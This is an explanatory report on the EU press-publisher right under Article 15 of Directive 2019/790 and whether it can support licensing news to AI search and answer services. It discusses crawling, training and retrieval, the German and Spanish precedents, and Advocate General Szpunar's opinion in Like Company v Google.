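# The EU press-publisher right as a model for licensing news to AI answer services

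## How news articles reach search pages and AI answers

The press-publisher right, created by Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive (EU) 2019/790), lets publishers of newspapers and magazines authorise or prohibit the online use of their articles by search engines, social networks and similar services. The right is exclusive, so a service needs permission before the use happens, and publishers can sell that permission. The services legislators had in mind mostly showed a headline, a line or two of text and a link. Since then, companies such as Google and OpenAI have released services that fetch news articles and write their own answers from them, sometimes without a link. Can a right designed for links and extracts give publishers a basis for licensing articles to these newer services?

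The EU's Court of Justice is close to answering part of the question. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google Ireland over answers from Google's chatbot Gemini, and the Hungarian court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice. An Advocate General, a member of the court who advises its judges, delivered a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026, and the judges had not ruled by early December. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) divides the publishers' complaint into two parts. The first is that companies take articles from publishers' websites without authorisation or payment. The second is that the summaries these companies produce may replace the articles and reduce the publishers' revenue. Both parts depend on what happens to an article after a newspaper puts it online.

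In an invented example, a reporter at a regional newspaper in Portugal obtains an engineers' report on a road bridge and writes 600 words about it. The cables have corroded, the council will close the bridge in March for eighteen months, and ambulances will need an extra twenty minutes to reach the hospital. The newspaper publishes the article on its website at six in the morning.

### The search page

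Google's guide for website owners describes search as three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. A crawler is a program that visits websites and copies their pages. Google's crawler, Googlebot, finds the bridge article by following a link from a page it already knows, such as the newspaper's front page, or by reading a list of addresses the newspaper submits. It downloads the text, images and video. It also runs the page's code in a recent version of Chrome, because many sites load their text that way. Google therefore copies the whole article, although it will show only a small part of it.

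During indexing, Google analyses the text, title and images, notes signals such as language and country, and stores what it has collected in its index, a database spread over thousands of computers. The index has to hold the text in some form, since Google picks the extract to suit each query. Google also groups pages with similar content and selects one to show. If the bridge story were an agency report that thirty sites had printed, the link in the results might lead to another newspaper's copy.

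Later that morning someone searches for the name of the bridge. Google's systems find matching pages in the index, rank them by hundreds of factors and display a snippet, which is the headline and a short extract beside a link. The searcher learns that the bridge will close but has to click to find out about the ambulances.

### The article as training text

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, before anyone uses the model. To train a model, a developer first collects a very large body of text, partly with crawlers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs a crawler called GPTBot for this purpose. If GPTBot copies the bridge article, the text may become one of many millions of documents in the collection.

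Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a number. At every position in the article, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens before it. The training software measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. If the model gave "corroded" a probability of 0.02, the error is about 3.9; at 0.5, it would be about 0.7. The software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process on more text.

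After training, the developer may keep its copy of the collection and use it again for later models. The model's parameters also remain, but they contain no file that corresponds to the article. At the March 2026 hearing in the Like Company case, a lawyer for Google said that the model picks up linguistic patterns and builds new text by predicting the next word. Courthouse News' *News publisher rails against lack of compensation for Google AI overviews* reports that one of the judges, Octavia Spineanu-Matei, then asked whether Google accepted a risk of memorisation, where a model can reproduce a passage from its training text. Google's side conceded that it could not entirely exclude this, but said there was no evidence of it in the case. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, such as a widely reprinted agency report, than a single article from a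 regional newspaper.

Users of the finished model usually see nothing that anyone could trace to the bridge article. Training alone would also be of little use to someone asking about the bridge that week, because a model contains nothing published after its developer stopped collecting text. A service that answers questions about today's news therefore needs another way to get it.

### Retrieval and the generated answer

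News articles can reach AI answers through retrieval, which means fetching web pages when a user asks a question so that the model can write its answer from them. Engineers also call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

When a resident asks an AI answer service whether ambulances will still reach the hospital once the bridge closes, the service first turns the question into search queries. Google calls this step "query fan-out" in its guide to the AI features of its search engine. The model generates several related queries that run at the same time, which for the bridge might concern the closing date, the detour and the council's emergency plan. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT also typically rewrites the question into narrower queries when it uses outside search providers, and may send more after reviewing the first results.

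Google uses the queries to retrieve pages from the same index that supplies its ordinary results. OpenAI has its own index, and its software can also visit a page when the user asks a question, making a fresh copy of the article. The service then places text from the pages in the model's input, next to the question. The model predicts one token after another, as it did in training, but the reporter's sentences are now part of what it predicts from, which makes "twenty minutes" a far more probable continuation than any other figure.

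Retrieval leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The text in the input is used for that one answer, while the copy in the index remains available for later ones. The resident reads, in perhaps three generated sentences, that the bridge will close in March and stay closed for eighteen months, and that ambulances will take twenty minutes longer. The model may have combined the newspaper's article with a council press release and a rival's story. The answer may reuse the reporter's phrasing or only the facts. It may include a link, but the resident has already learned what a searcher would have clicked on the snippet to find out.

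Companies do not always accept that their products work like this. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright*, Google argued in the Like Company case that Gemini neither stores nor retrieves copies of articles, and that any resemblance to them was incidental. Szpunar thought instead that Gemini had presumably used Like Company's articles to answer users, and that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on them. Google does plainly describe retrieval for the AI features in its search engine, which are separate products from the Gemini chatbot.

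A single copy can serve more than one of these purposes. OpenAI has separate crawler names for search and training, but if a site allows both, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes. A page can appear in Google's AI answers only if it is in Google's index and eligible for a snippet. A newspaper that counts crawler visits in its server logs therefore learns little about how the copies are used, which is a problem for anyone hoping to charge per crawl.

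### Crawling in return for visits

For most of the web's history, publishers let search engines copy their pages without payment because search engines sent them readers. No contract set this out, and either side could end the arrangement. Google pays nothing to crawl an ordinary page, accepts no money for crawling a site more often or ranking it higher, and does not promise to crawl, index or show any page. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* still refers to a "value exchange with the web" and to billions of clicks a day. Stein and Zaidi (2025), in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, likewise present those clicks as a source of revenue for websites. Both statements come from Google, which has an interest in the point, though few publishers would dispute that the visits had value.

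Newspapers earn money from visits mainly through advertising and subscriptions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bridge article draws 10,000 visits from search. If visitors open an average of one and a half pages, each with four advertisements, the newspaper shows 60,000 advertisements and earns €300 at €5 per thousand. If one visitor in a thousand also subscribes at €8 a month, the ten new subscribers bring in €80 a month, or €960 over a year if they all stay. Subscription income comes more slowly and depends on readers seeing the newspaper often enough to want it, so a lost visit can cost the newspaper more than the advertising income from one page.

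An answer that satisfies the reader on the spot earns the newspaper neither kind of income, however large the loss turns out to be. Mondaq reports that Like Company made this argument about its own advertising. The company that writes the answer can sell advertising beside it. Google has long sold advertising on its results pages, and ChatGPT now carries advertisements too, with a dedicated OpenAI crawler checking the pages that advertisers submit. A licence fee could replace some of the income that newspapers used to earn when readers visited their sites.

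### The companies that would need a licence

Google and Microsoft run general search engines and also generate AI answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Mistral develop or operate AI services but have no dominant search engine. A publisher in dispute with Google must therefore also consider its visits from ordinary search, which is not a concern in a dispute with Anthropic.

Google matters most because of its size. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that assesses media and technology for children, cites an estimate of 14 billion queries a day. Google Search has two AI features: AI Overviews, which are summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, a conversational version of search that replaces the results list with a generated answer. On 12 November, Google announced that it was bringing a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, to Search worldwide (Stein, 2026). The changes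 include more images, comparison tables and interactive tools, and a wider range of websites to draw on (Sood, 2026).

Over the same year, Google changed how these answers show their sources. In May, Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that links would appear beside the sentences they support, that desktop users could hover over a link to preview the site, and that links to a reader's own news subscriptions would be labelled. Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search* describes a row of original news reports beneath AI Overviews. In October, Google said it would place links higher in its answers more often and use larger, illustrated links in "Dive Deeper", a section at the end of some responses (Li, 2026, *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*). When that section reached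 AI Mode in November, Keverenge (2026) noted in *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode* that readers must still scroll past the answer to find it. The resident asking about the bridge would now probably see several links, with the most conspicuous ones below the answer.

Microsoft added written answers to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, with numbered notes that linked to web pages. It later used the same format in its assistant, Copilot.

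ChatGPT began as a chatbot without web access and has moved towards search. *Introducing ChatGPT search*, OpenAI's 2024 launch announcement, showed a Sources button that opened a list of references, and offered publishers the prospect of a broader audience. Web search is now available to all ChatGPT users, including those who have not signed in, and ChatGPT may search without being asked. OpenAI says that answers that use web search "may include citations", and warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. Users can select a citation to open the page, and a Sources panel, when available, lists the cited pages and other relevant links. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Testing Web Results, See More & Other Search Results Formats*, collected users' screenshots in November of ChatGPT showing plain web results, in one case before the answer and in another below it, but could not reproduce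 those results. If OpenAI adopts that layout, ChatGPT answers will look much like a Google results page.

Some publishers already have contracts with OpenAI. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* that new data showed no difference in how OpenAI's own index served licensed and unlicensed sites. A publisher weighing a deal therefore has reason to ask what the licence adds beyond the payment.

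Perplexity built its business on generated answers with numbered links to web pages. According to *AI Crawler bots (Claude, ChatGPT, Google)* (2025), a list on a programmer's blog, the company's main crawler gathers pages to link in its results and does not collect text for training foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Mistral, a French developer, added web search with citations to its chatbot Le Chat in November 2024.

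Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses web search in its own products and sells it to software developers. It describes a sequence much like the one above, in which Claude generates a query, retrieves results, analyses them and returns an answer with citations. Claude can run several searches in a row, using earlier results to shape later queries. *Web search tool*, an Anthropic guide for developers, describes a final response with cited sources, and in the format given in Anthropic's *Search results*, each citation includes the source and title. But the developer who buys the tool builds the screen the user sees. The resident might read about the bridge in a travel or logistics application from a firm that has never dealt with the newspaper, and a licence would have to settle whether Anthropic's permission covers that firm too.

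## What Article 15 lets press publishers authorise or prohibit

The Portuguese newspaper can sell a licence only if it holds a right that a search engine or AI company would infringe by using the bridge article without permission. It may hold both the copyright in the article, if the reporter has transferred it, and the press-publisher right, which the newspaper holds as soon as it publishes the article.

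### Why publishers wanted a right of their own

Copyright in a newspaper article normally starts with the person who wrote it. The publisher acquires it through employment law or a contract, on terms that differ between countries and contributors. A single article might include a staff reporter's text, two paragraphs from a news agency and a freelancer's photograph. If a media monitoring company copied a thousand of the newspaper's articles and sold them to its clients, the newspaper might have to prove that it held the copyright in each one.

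According to Recital 54 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), where the law does not recognise publishers as rightholders, licensing and enforcement are "often complex and inefficient", and publishers find it harder to recoup their investment. The recital gives this difficulty as a reason for the new right. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a directive's binding articles.

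Article 15 creates a related right, which protects a business that invests in producing or distributing works, as record companies' rights in their recordings do. To rely on it, a publisher has to show only that it published the item. Authors keep their own copyright, so a licence under Article 15 does not by itself permit use of a freelancer's photograph. A publisher that wants to license everything in an article also needs contracts that let it license its contributors' work.

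### Who holds the right, and what it covers

The right's holder must be a publisher established in an EU member state, with its registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the Union. News agencies qualify when they publish. A newspaper company based only in London or New York does not qualify and would have to rely on copyright.

Article 2(4), as quoted by Szpunar, defines a press publication as a collection consisting mainly of journalistic writing. It must be an item within a periodical or regularly updated title, and it must aim to inform the general public about news or other topics. A news publisher or another service provider must also have initiated it, control it and take editorial responsibility for it. Daily newspapers, subscription magazines and news websites qualify, on paper or online, but scientific journals do not, and neither does an engineer's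 personal blog about bridges.

The right covers two acts, both taken from the EU's 2001 copyright directive. Reproduction means copying by any means, in whole or in part, and includes temporary copies. Making available to the public means putting something where people can reach it at a time and place of their choosing, as a website does. When Googlebot downloads the bridge article, Google reproduces it. A news app that displays the full text also makes it available. A company that copies articles without showing them to anyone may therefore need permission, unless an exception applies. The exceptions in the 2001 directive also apply to this right, so an online magazine can quote two sentences of the article to criticise them. The text and data mining exception also applies, unless the newspaper has reserved its rights.

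Only online use by information society service providers can infringe the right. EU law defines their services as those that someone normally pays for and that are provided at a distance, by electronic means and at the user's individual request. In *VG Media v Google* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated search engines as services of this kind, although searchers pay nothing. A printed weekly that copied the bridge article onto paper would fall outside Article 15, and the newspaper would have to sue for copyright infringement instead.

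Protection lasts two years, counted from 1 January of the year after publication. If the newspaper publishes the bridge article in February 2026, the right expires at the end of 2028. Article 15 does not apply to anything first published before 6 June 2019. A licence for the newspaper's archive would therefore rest almost entirely on copyright, which lasts for decades.

Authors are entitled to "an appropriate share" of what publishers receive from online services for the use of their publications. The provision, reproduced in the legal database IPPT's *Article 15*, sets no percentage. ILP Lab (2019), a legal research group at the University of Amsterdam, argued that journalists would struggle to work out what share was appropriate. It also pointed out that the directive's reference to national rules on employment contracts does not help freelancers, who have no such contracts. Article 15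 does protect freelancers in another way, because publishers cannot use the right against authors whose works appear in their publications. For example, if a photographer gave a newspaper only a non-exclusive licence, the newspaper cannot stop a website that has its own licence from using the same picture.

### What remains free

The right does not apply to private or non-commercial use by individuals. If a resident pastes the bridge article into a message to her neighbours, the newspaper cannot invoke Article 15 against her. It may still have a copyright claim, because the excluded acts remain subject to the earlier rules, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The new copyright directive* (2019) explains.

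The right also does not cover hyperlinks, so a local cycling club or a search engine can link to the bridge article without asking the publisher. This exclusion applies only to the act of linking, and the text beside the link needs a separate justification.

The usual justification for unlicensed use is the exclusion for "individual words or very short extracts", which has caused most of the argument. The directive sets no maximum length. According to Recital 58, such small uses may not undermine publishers' investment, but courts should not read the exclusion so widely that the right loses its effect. For example, a search engine might show the line "Corroded cables will close the bridge for eighteen months from March". The line is only eleven words long, but it tells many readers all they wanted to know.

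National legislatures have dealt with this tension differently. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Taking freedom of information seriously* (2022), Spanish law exempts a very short extract only if its use neither harms publishers' investment nor affects the right's effectiveness. A Finnish draft left out the exclusion and instead extended the right to any part of a publication that is substantial in quantity or quality. The blog also reports that in France an extract affects the right's effectiveness in particular when it replaces the article or spares the reader from consulting it. A French court could therefore require permission for the eleven-word line, while a court that simply counted words would probably not. A search engine that shows the same line across the EU may face both approaches.

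Facts also fall outside the right, under recital 57. Once the newspaper reports that the cables have corroded and that ambulances will take twenty minutes longer, a rival can report both points in its own words, even if the engineers' report took months to obtain. This exclusion matters for generated answers because they often repeat an article's facts without most of its wording.

### Permission and payment

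An exclusive right lets its holder authorise or prohibit a use before it happens, while a remuneration right entitles its holder to payment for a use it cannot prevent. Either right can lead to payment, so the difference is clearest when the parties fail to agree.

Suppose a service offers the newspaper €2,000 a year and the newspaper wants €10,000. With an exclusive right, the service has to stop using the articles if there is no deal, so the newspaper's leverage depends on how much the service would suffer from losing them. With a remuneration right, the service can keep using the articles while a court, regulator or collecting society (an organisation that licenses rights for many owners at once) sets the amount. The newspaper cannot threaten to withdraw its articles, but it is paid even if the two sides cannot agree. The service can still avoid paying by no longer using the articles.

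Legislators also have to decide whether publishers may waive payment, as Article 15 allows. According to the CJEU's press release on the Meta judgment, *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications* (2026), a national law may provide for payment only in return for an authorisation that publishers remain free to refuse or to grant without charge. Before the directive, Germany tried an exclusive right that publishers could license for free, and Spain tried a payment that they could not waive.

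### Germany's exclusive right

From 1 August 2013, German publishers of newspapers and magazines could control whether commercial search engines and similar services made their articles available to the public. The right expired one year after publication and did not cover very short extracts or copying as such.

VG Media, a collecting society for publishers and broadcasters, wanted Google to pay for the text and images in its search results. Google refused. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *VG Media/Google*, Google first threatened to remove publishers from its results, and later to stop showing extracts and thumbnail images for those that would not grant free use. It announced the policy for Google News on 2 October 2014, and on 23 October it cut back the display of publishers that had not agreed. Axel Springer, which publishes the newspapers *Bild* and *Die Welt*, and other VG Media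 members held out until 5 November, when they gave Google a free licence (dates from Calzada and Gil 2016, *What Do News Aggregators Do?*).

Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, put the loss at nearly 40 per cent of traffic and almost 80 per cent of the traffic from Google News. The economists Calzada and Gil found a much smaller effect. They used desktop browsing estimates from SimilarWeb and a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Daily visits to ten Springer sites fell by about 7 per cent relative to other German sites. They found no statistically significant fall across all the sampled VG Media sites that held out, taken together. The published version of their paper, *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, puts the Springer figure at 8 per cent.

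Döpfner's figure is easier to reconcile with theirs if it referred only to visits from search engines. Those made up about a quarter of the traffic to German sites in the sample, so losing 40 per cent of them would reduce total visits by about 10 per cent. Even a 7 per cent loss was hard for Springer to accept while competitors that had agreed to Google's terms kept their pictures and longer extracts. Any publisher that refused those terms alone risked losing readers to its rivals.

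Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, report that only Google received a free licence, and that the German services GMX, Web.de and T-Online scaled down or discontinued their news aggregation from August 2014. The law was meant to make search engines pay, but its main effect on the market was that the largest one paid nothing while some of its smaller competitors cut back.

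The courts gave publishers little help. A Berlin court found in 2016 that Google had not abused its market position, and an appeal was still pending three years later. In September 2019, the CJEU held that Germany should have notified the draft law to the European Commission because it was a technical regulation aimed at online services. Germany had not, so publishers could not enforce the law. The ruling left open how long a free extract could be. leistungsschutzrecht.info (2019), a website critical of the law, said nobody could be certain what the wording meant.

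The missing notification was a procedural mistake that does not affect the EU right. But publishers gave Google its free licence in October 2014, almost five years before the ruling. They still believed the law was valid then, so correct notification would not have strengthened their position.

### Spain's compulsory payment

Spain's 2014 reform required services that showed links with extracts of news to pay publishers a fee. Publishers could not prevent the use of short extracts or waive the payment. Calzada and Gil explain that if the fee were voluntary, some publishers might strike their own deals with Google and put the others at a disadvantage. By making the fee mandatory, Spain's legislators removed the weakness that undid VG Media's members.

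Google News carried no advertising in Spain, and the company said the fee would make the service unprofitable. Google closed the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014, two weeks before the law took effect, though its ordinary search engine stayed available there. Yahoo and Bing also withdrew their news services. Google News returned in 2022, after Spain implemented the directive and publishers could negotiate their own terms.

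The closure let economists measure how the service had affected visits to publishers' sites. Calzada and Gil compared 46 Spanish sites with French ones between June 2014 and May 2015. In their preferred estimate, daily visits to the Spanish sites fell by 11 per cent. A simpler version, which did not allow for different trends in the two countries, gave 17 to 20 per cent, so the result depends a good deal on how the countries are compared. INFORMS's *News Aggregator Websites Play Critical Role in Driving Readers* (2020) reports that the published study used France and Italy for comparison and found a fall of between 8 and 14 per cent. The loss was larger at sites with fewer visits. Direct visits, where readers type in a newspaper's address, fell too, perhaps because Google News had introduced people to newspapers they later visited directly.

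Athey and colleagues followed individual readers instead of sites. From the browsing records of Spanish users of Microsoft products, they matched 2,317 people who had used Google News with 2,317 who had not but who read the same amounts and kinds of news after it closed. Before the closure, the Google News users had read about 20 per cent more news in total, counting the Google News front page, and had viewed about 10 per cent more pages on publishers' own sites. These differences were due to Google News if the two groups had the same tastes and using Google News had not permanently changed people's reading habits.

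The extra reading went mostly to smaller publishers. People who had Google News viewed about 26 per cent more pages on sites outside the 20 largest. Their total page views on the top 20 sites did not differ significantly, but they viewed more articles and fewer front pages, where those publishers earned much of their advertising income. This may help explain why the association of large Spanish newspapers lobbied for the fee while an association of periodical publishers opposed it.

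The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, but their similar percentages are weaker confirmation than they seem. Athey and colleagues measured only people who had used Google News, whereas Calzada and Gil measured visits from everyone. If only some Spanish readers used Google News, a 10 per cent fall among them should have produced a smaller fall overall. Either the service also affected other readers, for instance through links its users shared, or the comparison with France reflected something besides the closure.

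### The case against the right, and the reply

Many copyright scholars opposed the European proposal between its publication in 2016 and its adoption in 2019. In April 2018, 169 European academics signed an open letter in which they argued that the right would create broad ownership of news and information and could strengthen large media groups and platforms at the expense of smaller ones.

Critics also doubted that publishers needed the new right. If the problem was proving ownership of a thousand articles, the law could presume that a publisher was entitled to enforce its authors' copyright. Therese Comodini Cachia, then responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, suggested such a presumption in 2017. It would have spared publishers much of the paperwork without giving anyone a new claim over the same text. Legislators instead chose a right that *TL;DR Article 15*, a guide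 by Communia, a group that campaigns for the public domain, describes as a new layer of exclusive rights on top of copyright. A news service must therefore deal with both layers in each country where it operates, without a settled rule on how much text is free to use.

The practical objection was based on what happened in Germany and Spain. Publishers, especially small ones, had gained from Google News and so had reason to want their articles shown. German publishers gave in within two weeks when Google refused to pay, and when Spain made payment compulsory, Google News closed there. On this view, a new right could not produce revenue because it would not change what either side could do without a deal.

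Supporters had a reasonable argument that the right was needed. A presumption would still have left publishers enforcing copyright, which protects only an author's original expression. A plain factual sentence from the bridge article might not qualify, so any dispute over an extract could become one about originality. A right based on investment avoids that question. But it also covers text that copyright would have left free, which was part of the scholars' objection, so the exclusion for very short extracts matters more.

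The traffic evidence does not show who should pay. An aggregator can send readers to newspapers and still profit from showing their articles, so a fair deal might have the aggregator pay the publisher, the publisher pay the aggregator, or neither pay. This is a reason to leave the terms to negotiation. Calzada and Gil reached much the same conclusion, according to the Smith School of Business' *A Google tax may be a bad idea after all*. Article 15 leaves more room for negotiation than the Spanish fee did, because a publisher that values the visits more than the money can license its articles for free.

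The critics were right that an exclusive right does not by itself give publishers bargaining power. German lawyers who sided with the publishers effectively conceded this when they turned to competition law, arguing that a dominant search engine abuses its position if its demand for free licences defeats the purpose of the legislation. Kluwer Copyright Blog warned in 2019 that the EU right was vulnerable to the same demand, and French publishers were already preparing to take Google to their competition authority.

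However, the evidence from Germany and Spain came from services that listed links, and publishers gave in to Google because they wanted the visits. A publisher has much less to lose by refusing a service that sends it hardly any readers, provided it can still appear in ordinary search results.

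## When a generated answer uses an article in the legal sense

A publisher can refuse permission, or charge for it, only when a service uses its articles in a way that Article 15 covers. Disputes over snippets are mostly about how many words the search engine shows, but a generated answer may contain none of the article's sentences and still tell readers everything they wanted to know. Like Company v Google is the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice. In his opinion, Advocate General Szpunar proposes a test for when such an answer needs the publisher's permission, though the judges may choose a different one.

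### Dolphins at Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several Hungarian news portals, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which covers the area around Lake Balaton. The site is free to read, and its advertising income depends on how many people visit. On 21 July 2023, it reported that Kozsó, a Hungarian singer, still hoped to put freshwater dolphins in an aquarium beside the lake, which he said he had dreamed of for more than 20 years.

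Some time later, a user asked Google's chatbot to summarise, in Hungarian, the balatonkornyeke.hu article about the singer's plan. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the chatbot described a special pool at Tihany, a peninsula in the lake, measuring 25 by 15 metres and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. It added that critics feared the dolphins would not adapt and that the building work would harm the environment. None of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

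Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, writes that the chatbot's reply accurately repeated the article's key information. But Google told the Hungarian court that the reply mentioned only some of the article's facts and that most of it was "hallucination", meaning text the model had made up. Both descriptions may be partly right, because a chatbot can get the singer, the dolphins and the lake right and still invent the pool. The invented part cannot support the publisher's claim, since Google cannot have copied it from the article.

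Bonadio also stresses that the user asked for a summary of one particular publication rather than for news about the singer. Few readers ask about a specific article. Naming the article should make a close retelling more likely, so Like Company chose an example that favoured its case.

Like Company claims that Google reproduced its articles and made them available to the public without consent between June 2023 and May 2024, through the chatbot first called Bard and later Gemini. The company confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles, so the case depends entirely on the press-publisher right.

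The Hungarian court referred four questions, which the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) sets out in full. The first is whether a chatbot communicates an article to the public when it displays text partly identical to a publisher's page, and whether it matters that the chatbot merely predicts the next word. The second is whether training a model involves reproduction, and the third is whether the text and data mining exception permits that reproduction. The fourth is whether a chatbot's provider reproduces a press publication when a user's instruction matches or refers to it and the chatbot then displays some or all of it.

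### Why the case turns on retrieval

Szpunar advised the Court to leave the two training questions unanswered. He found no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) had already called it "highly improbable" that copying during training led to the disputed answer. Retrieval is the more likely explanation, because the user named a website and a story and the chatbot draws on Google Search.

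He also gave a legal reason, which matters more for other publishers. Article 15 protects press publications only against online use, and he considers retrieval, but not training, an online use. A developer that trains a model on the bridge article uses it to adjust parameters before any reader is involved, whereas a chatbot that fetches the article to answer a resident's question uses it while providing an online service.

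The directive's text gives some support to the opposite view. The text and data mining exception lists the press-publisher right among the rights it limits, so legislators apparently expected some automated analysis to fall within Article 15. That analysis need not include training, because an online service might also analyse articles to answer users' requests. But if the Court follows Szpunar, publishers will have to rely on copyright to license articles for training, and Article 15 will support licences only for retrieval.

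Google also argued that Hungarian law did not apply, because it had not trained the chatbot in Hungary or on Hungarian hardware. Szpunar concluded that Article 15 can govern the chatbot's answers without breaching the principle of territoriality, under which a state's intellectual property rights apply only within its territory. If the rule depended on where the servers were, a company could avoid the right by moving them.

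### Facts, wording and access

Article 15 applies to online uses, but not every generated answer infringes it. According to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the CJEU's press release on the opinion, Szpunar holds that the right protects an article's particular form of expression but not the facts in it. It exists to protect the investment in producing the publication, and it should not give publishers a monopoly on the news itself. He therefore proposes that a chatbot engages the reproduction right in two situations, one concerning access and the other concerning expression.

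The access condition applies if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, in particular by bypassing an effective technical measure meant to restrict access or scraping. If the Portuguese newspaper puts its bridge article behind a paywall and an answer service bypasses the paywall to fetch the text, the newspaper has a claim over that copy even if the service passes on only a single fact.

The press release gives a paywall as its example of an effective measure. Many publishers rely instead on robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers it does not want. The file is only a notice, and a crawler can ignore it without bypassing any technical barrier. If judges decide that an effective measure must stop a crawler, publishers that use only robots.txt will have no claim under the access condition. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, advises developers to respect paywalls, login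 pages and blocks on scraping.

Under the expression condition, an answer infringes if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point that the user no longer needs the original. Both parts are required, so an answer that borrows one striking phrase does not meet the condition if its reader still needs the article. Nor does a list of dates and distances that gives the reader enough but does not resemble the article. Rijo reports that paraphrase does not by itself protect a chatbot company, so a service cannot escape the test by replacing each word with a synonym. National courts will have to decide how much of a story's structure, emphasis and choice of detail belongs to its expression.

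The parties had argued mainly about length. Like Company said that a service could use at most an article's title for free. It also objected to measuring a "very short extract" in proportion to the article, because services could then use long passages from long articles for free. Google replied that its answers stayed within the exclusion for very short extracts. Szpunar found that the use was not manifestly free and asked whether the answer replaced the article, a test similar to the one in French law for extracts.

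Google also relied on two exceptions, one for temporary copies and one for text and data mining. Szpunar accepted that some copies a chatbot makes during retrieval need no permission and others do, depending on the circumstances. After the March hearing, Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex had called one line of Szpunar's questioning problematic. The title of his article, Guadamuz (2026), *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, refers to the usual practice of assessing the copying of material into an AI system separately from the system's output. Szpunar keeps that separation for training, but under his approach to retrieval, a company's need for permission depends partly on the answer it later generates. A service that fetches the bridge article from an open website therefore cannot be sure at that moment whether it is infringing.

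### Making the article available to the public

Publishers also control whether a service makes their articles available to the public. Google argued that its chatbot reached no "new public", because anyone with an internet connection could already read Like Company's site.

That argument comes from cases about links. In *Svensson* (2014), the Court held that a website needs no permission to link to a freely available article, because the publisher has already made the article available to everyone the link could reach. In *Renckhoff* (2018), it held that a school needed permission to post its own copy of a photograph that was already free to view elsewhere. When a publisher changes or removes text on its own page, links to that page reflect the change, but copies posted elsewhere do not.

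On 19 November, Szpunar took a similar view of news in a separate case about Belgian law, according to the CJEU's *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court* (2026). He said that Article 15 does not apply when publishers put their own articles on an online service, but that a service that reuses an article already online carries out a separate act, which the publisher can authorise or prohibit.

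In Like Company, he concluded that a chatbot generally makes an article available if the article's expression is systematically recognisable in answers to queries about it. A single close retelling could therefore count as reproduction without counting as making available. For publishers this is mainly a problem of evidence, and Like Company produced one example. If the Portuguese newspaper asked a chatbot about its bridge article in 100 different ways and three answers followed the article closely, it would have found three possible reproductions. If 70 did, it would have good evidence that the article's expression was systematically recognisable.

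The distinction also affects Google's defence. The text and data mining exception covers extraction and reproduction but does not mention making available, as IPKat's *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025) points out. A company therefore cannot rely on that exception to systematically show users recognisable versions of articles.

### Who is responsible, and whether an open website means consent

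The user writes the prompt and the model generates the text, so it was unclear who, legally, had used the article. Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, as they might be for a service that promised subscribers retellings of the day's newspapers. He would also hold the provider responsible if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter such uses credibly and effectively.

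Cornelißen notes that the opinion does not specify these measures, and suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages, and comparing each answer with the original. A provider would need to check many answers, because a model can write a different one each time. This variation is no defence under Szpunar's test if an answer is recognisable, but it explains why a company could infringe without intending to.

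According to Schrepel's *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), Szpunar thought Google appeared to have taken appropriate measures. Rijo reports that Szpunar also thought Like Company's one example probably failed the test. Like Company could therefore persuade the Court that chatbots can infringe Article 15 and still lose when the Hungarian court in Budapest applies the ruling to the facts.

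Google also argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly consent to chatbots using them. Like Company answered that it had agreed only to appear in search results. Szpunar rejected Google's argument because the programs that collect pages for chatbots are not fundamentally different from those that index pages for search, and Google uses the same ones for both. A publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results, so leaving a site open does not show that it consents to other uses. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with his claim that his interpretation leaves publishers in a strong bargaining position.

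### Training, and how a publisher reserves its rights

Szpunar considered the training questions inadmissible but answered them for completeness. He warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases. A court could follow the rest of the opinion without adopting his answers on training.

Szpunar begins by accepting that training involves copying protected works. Article 4 of the directive permits anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rightholder has reserved the right. The directive defines such mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations. Training extracts patterns from text, so it fits this definition fairly easily. In his view, the Article 4 exception generally covers it.

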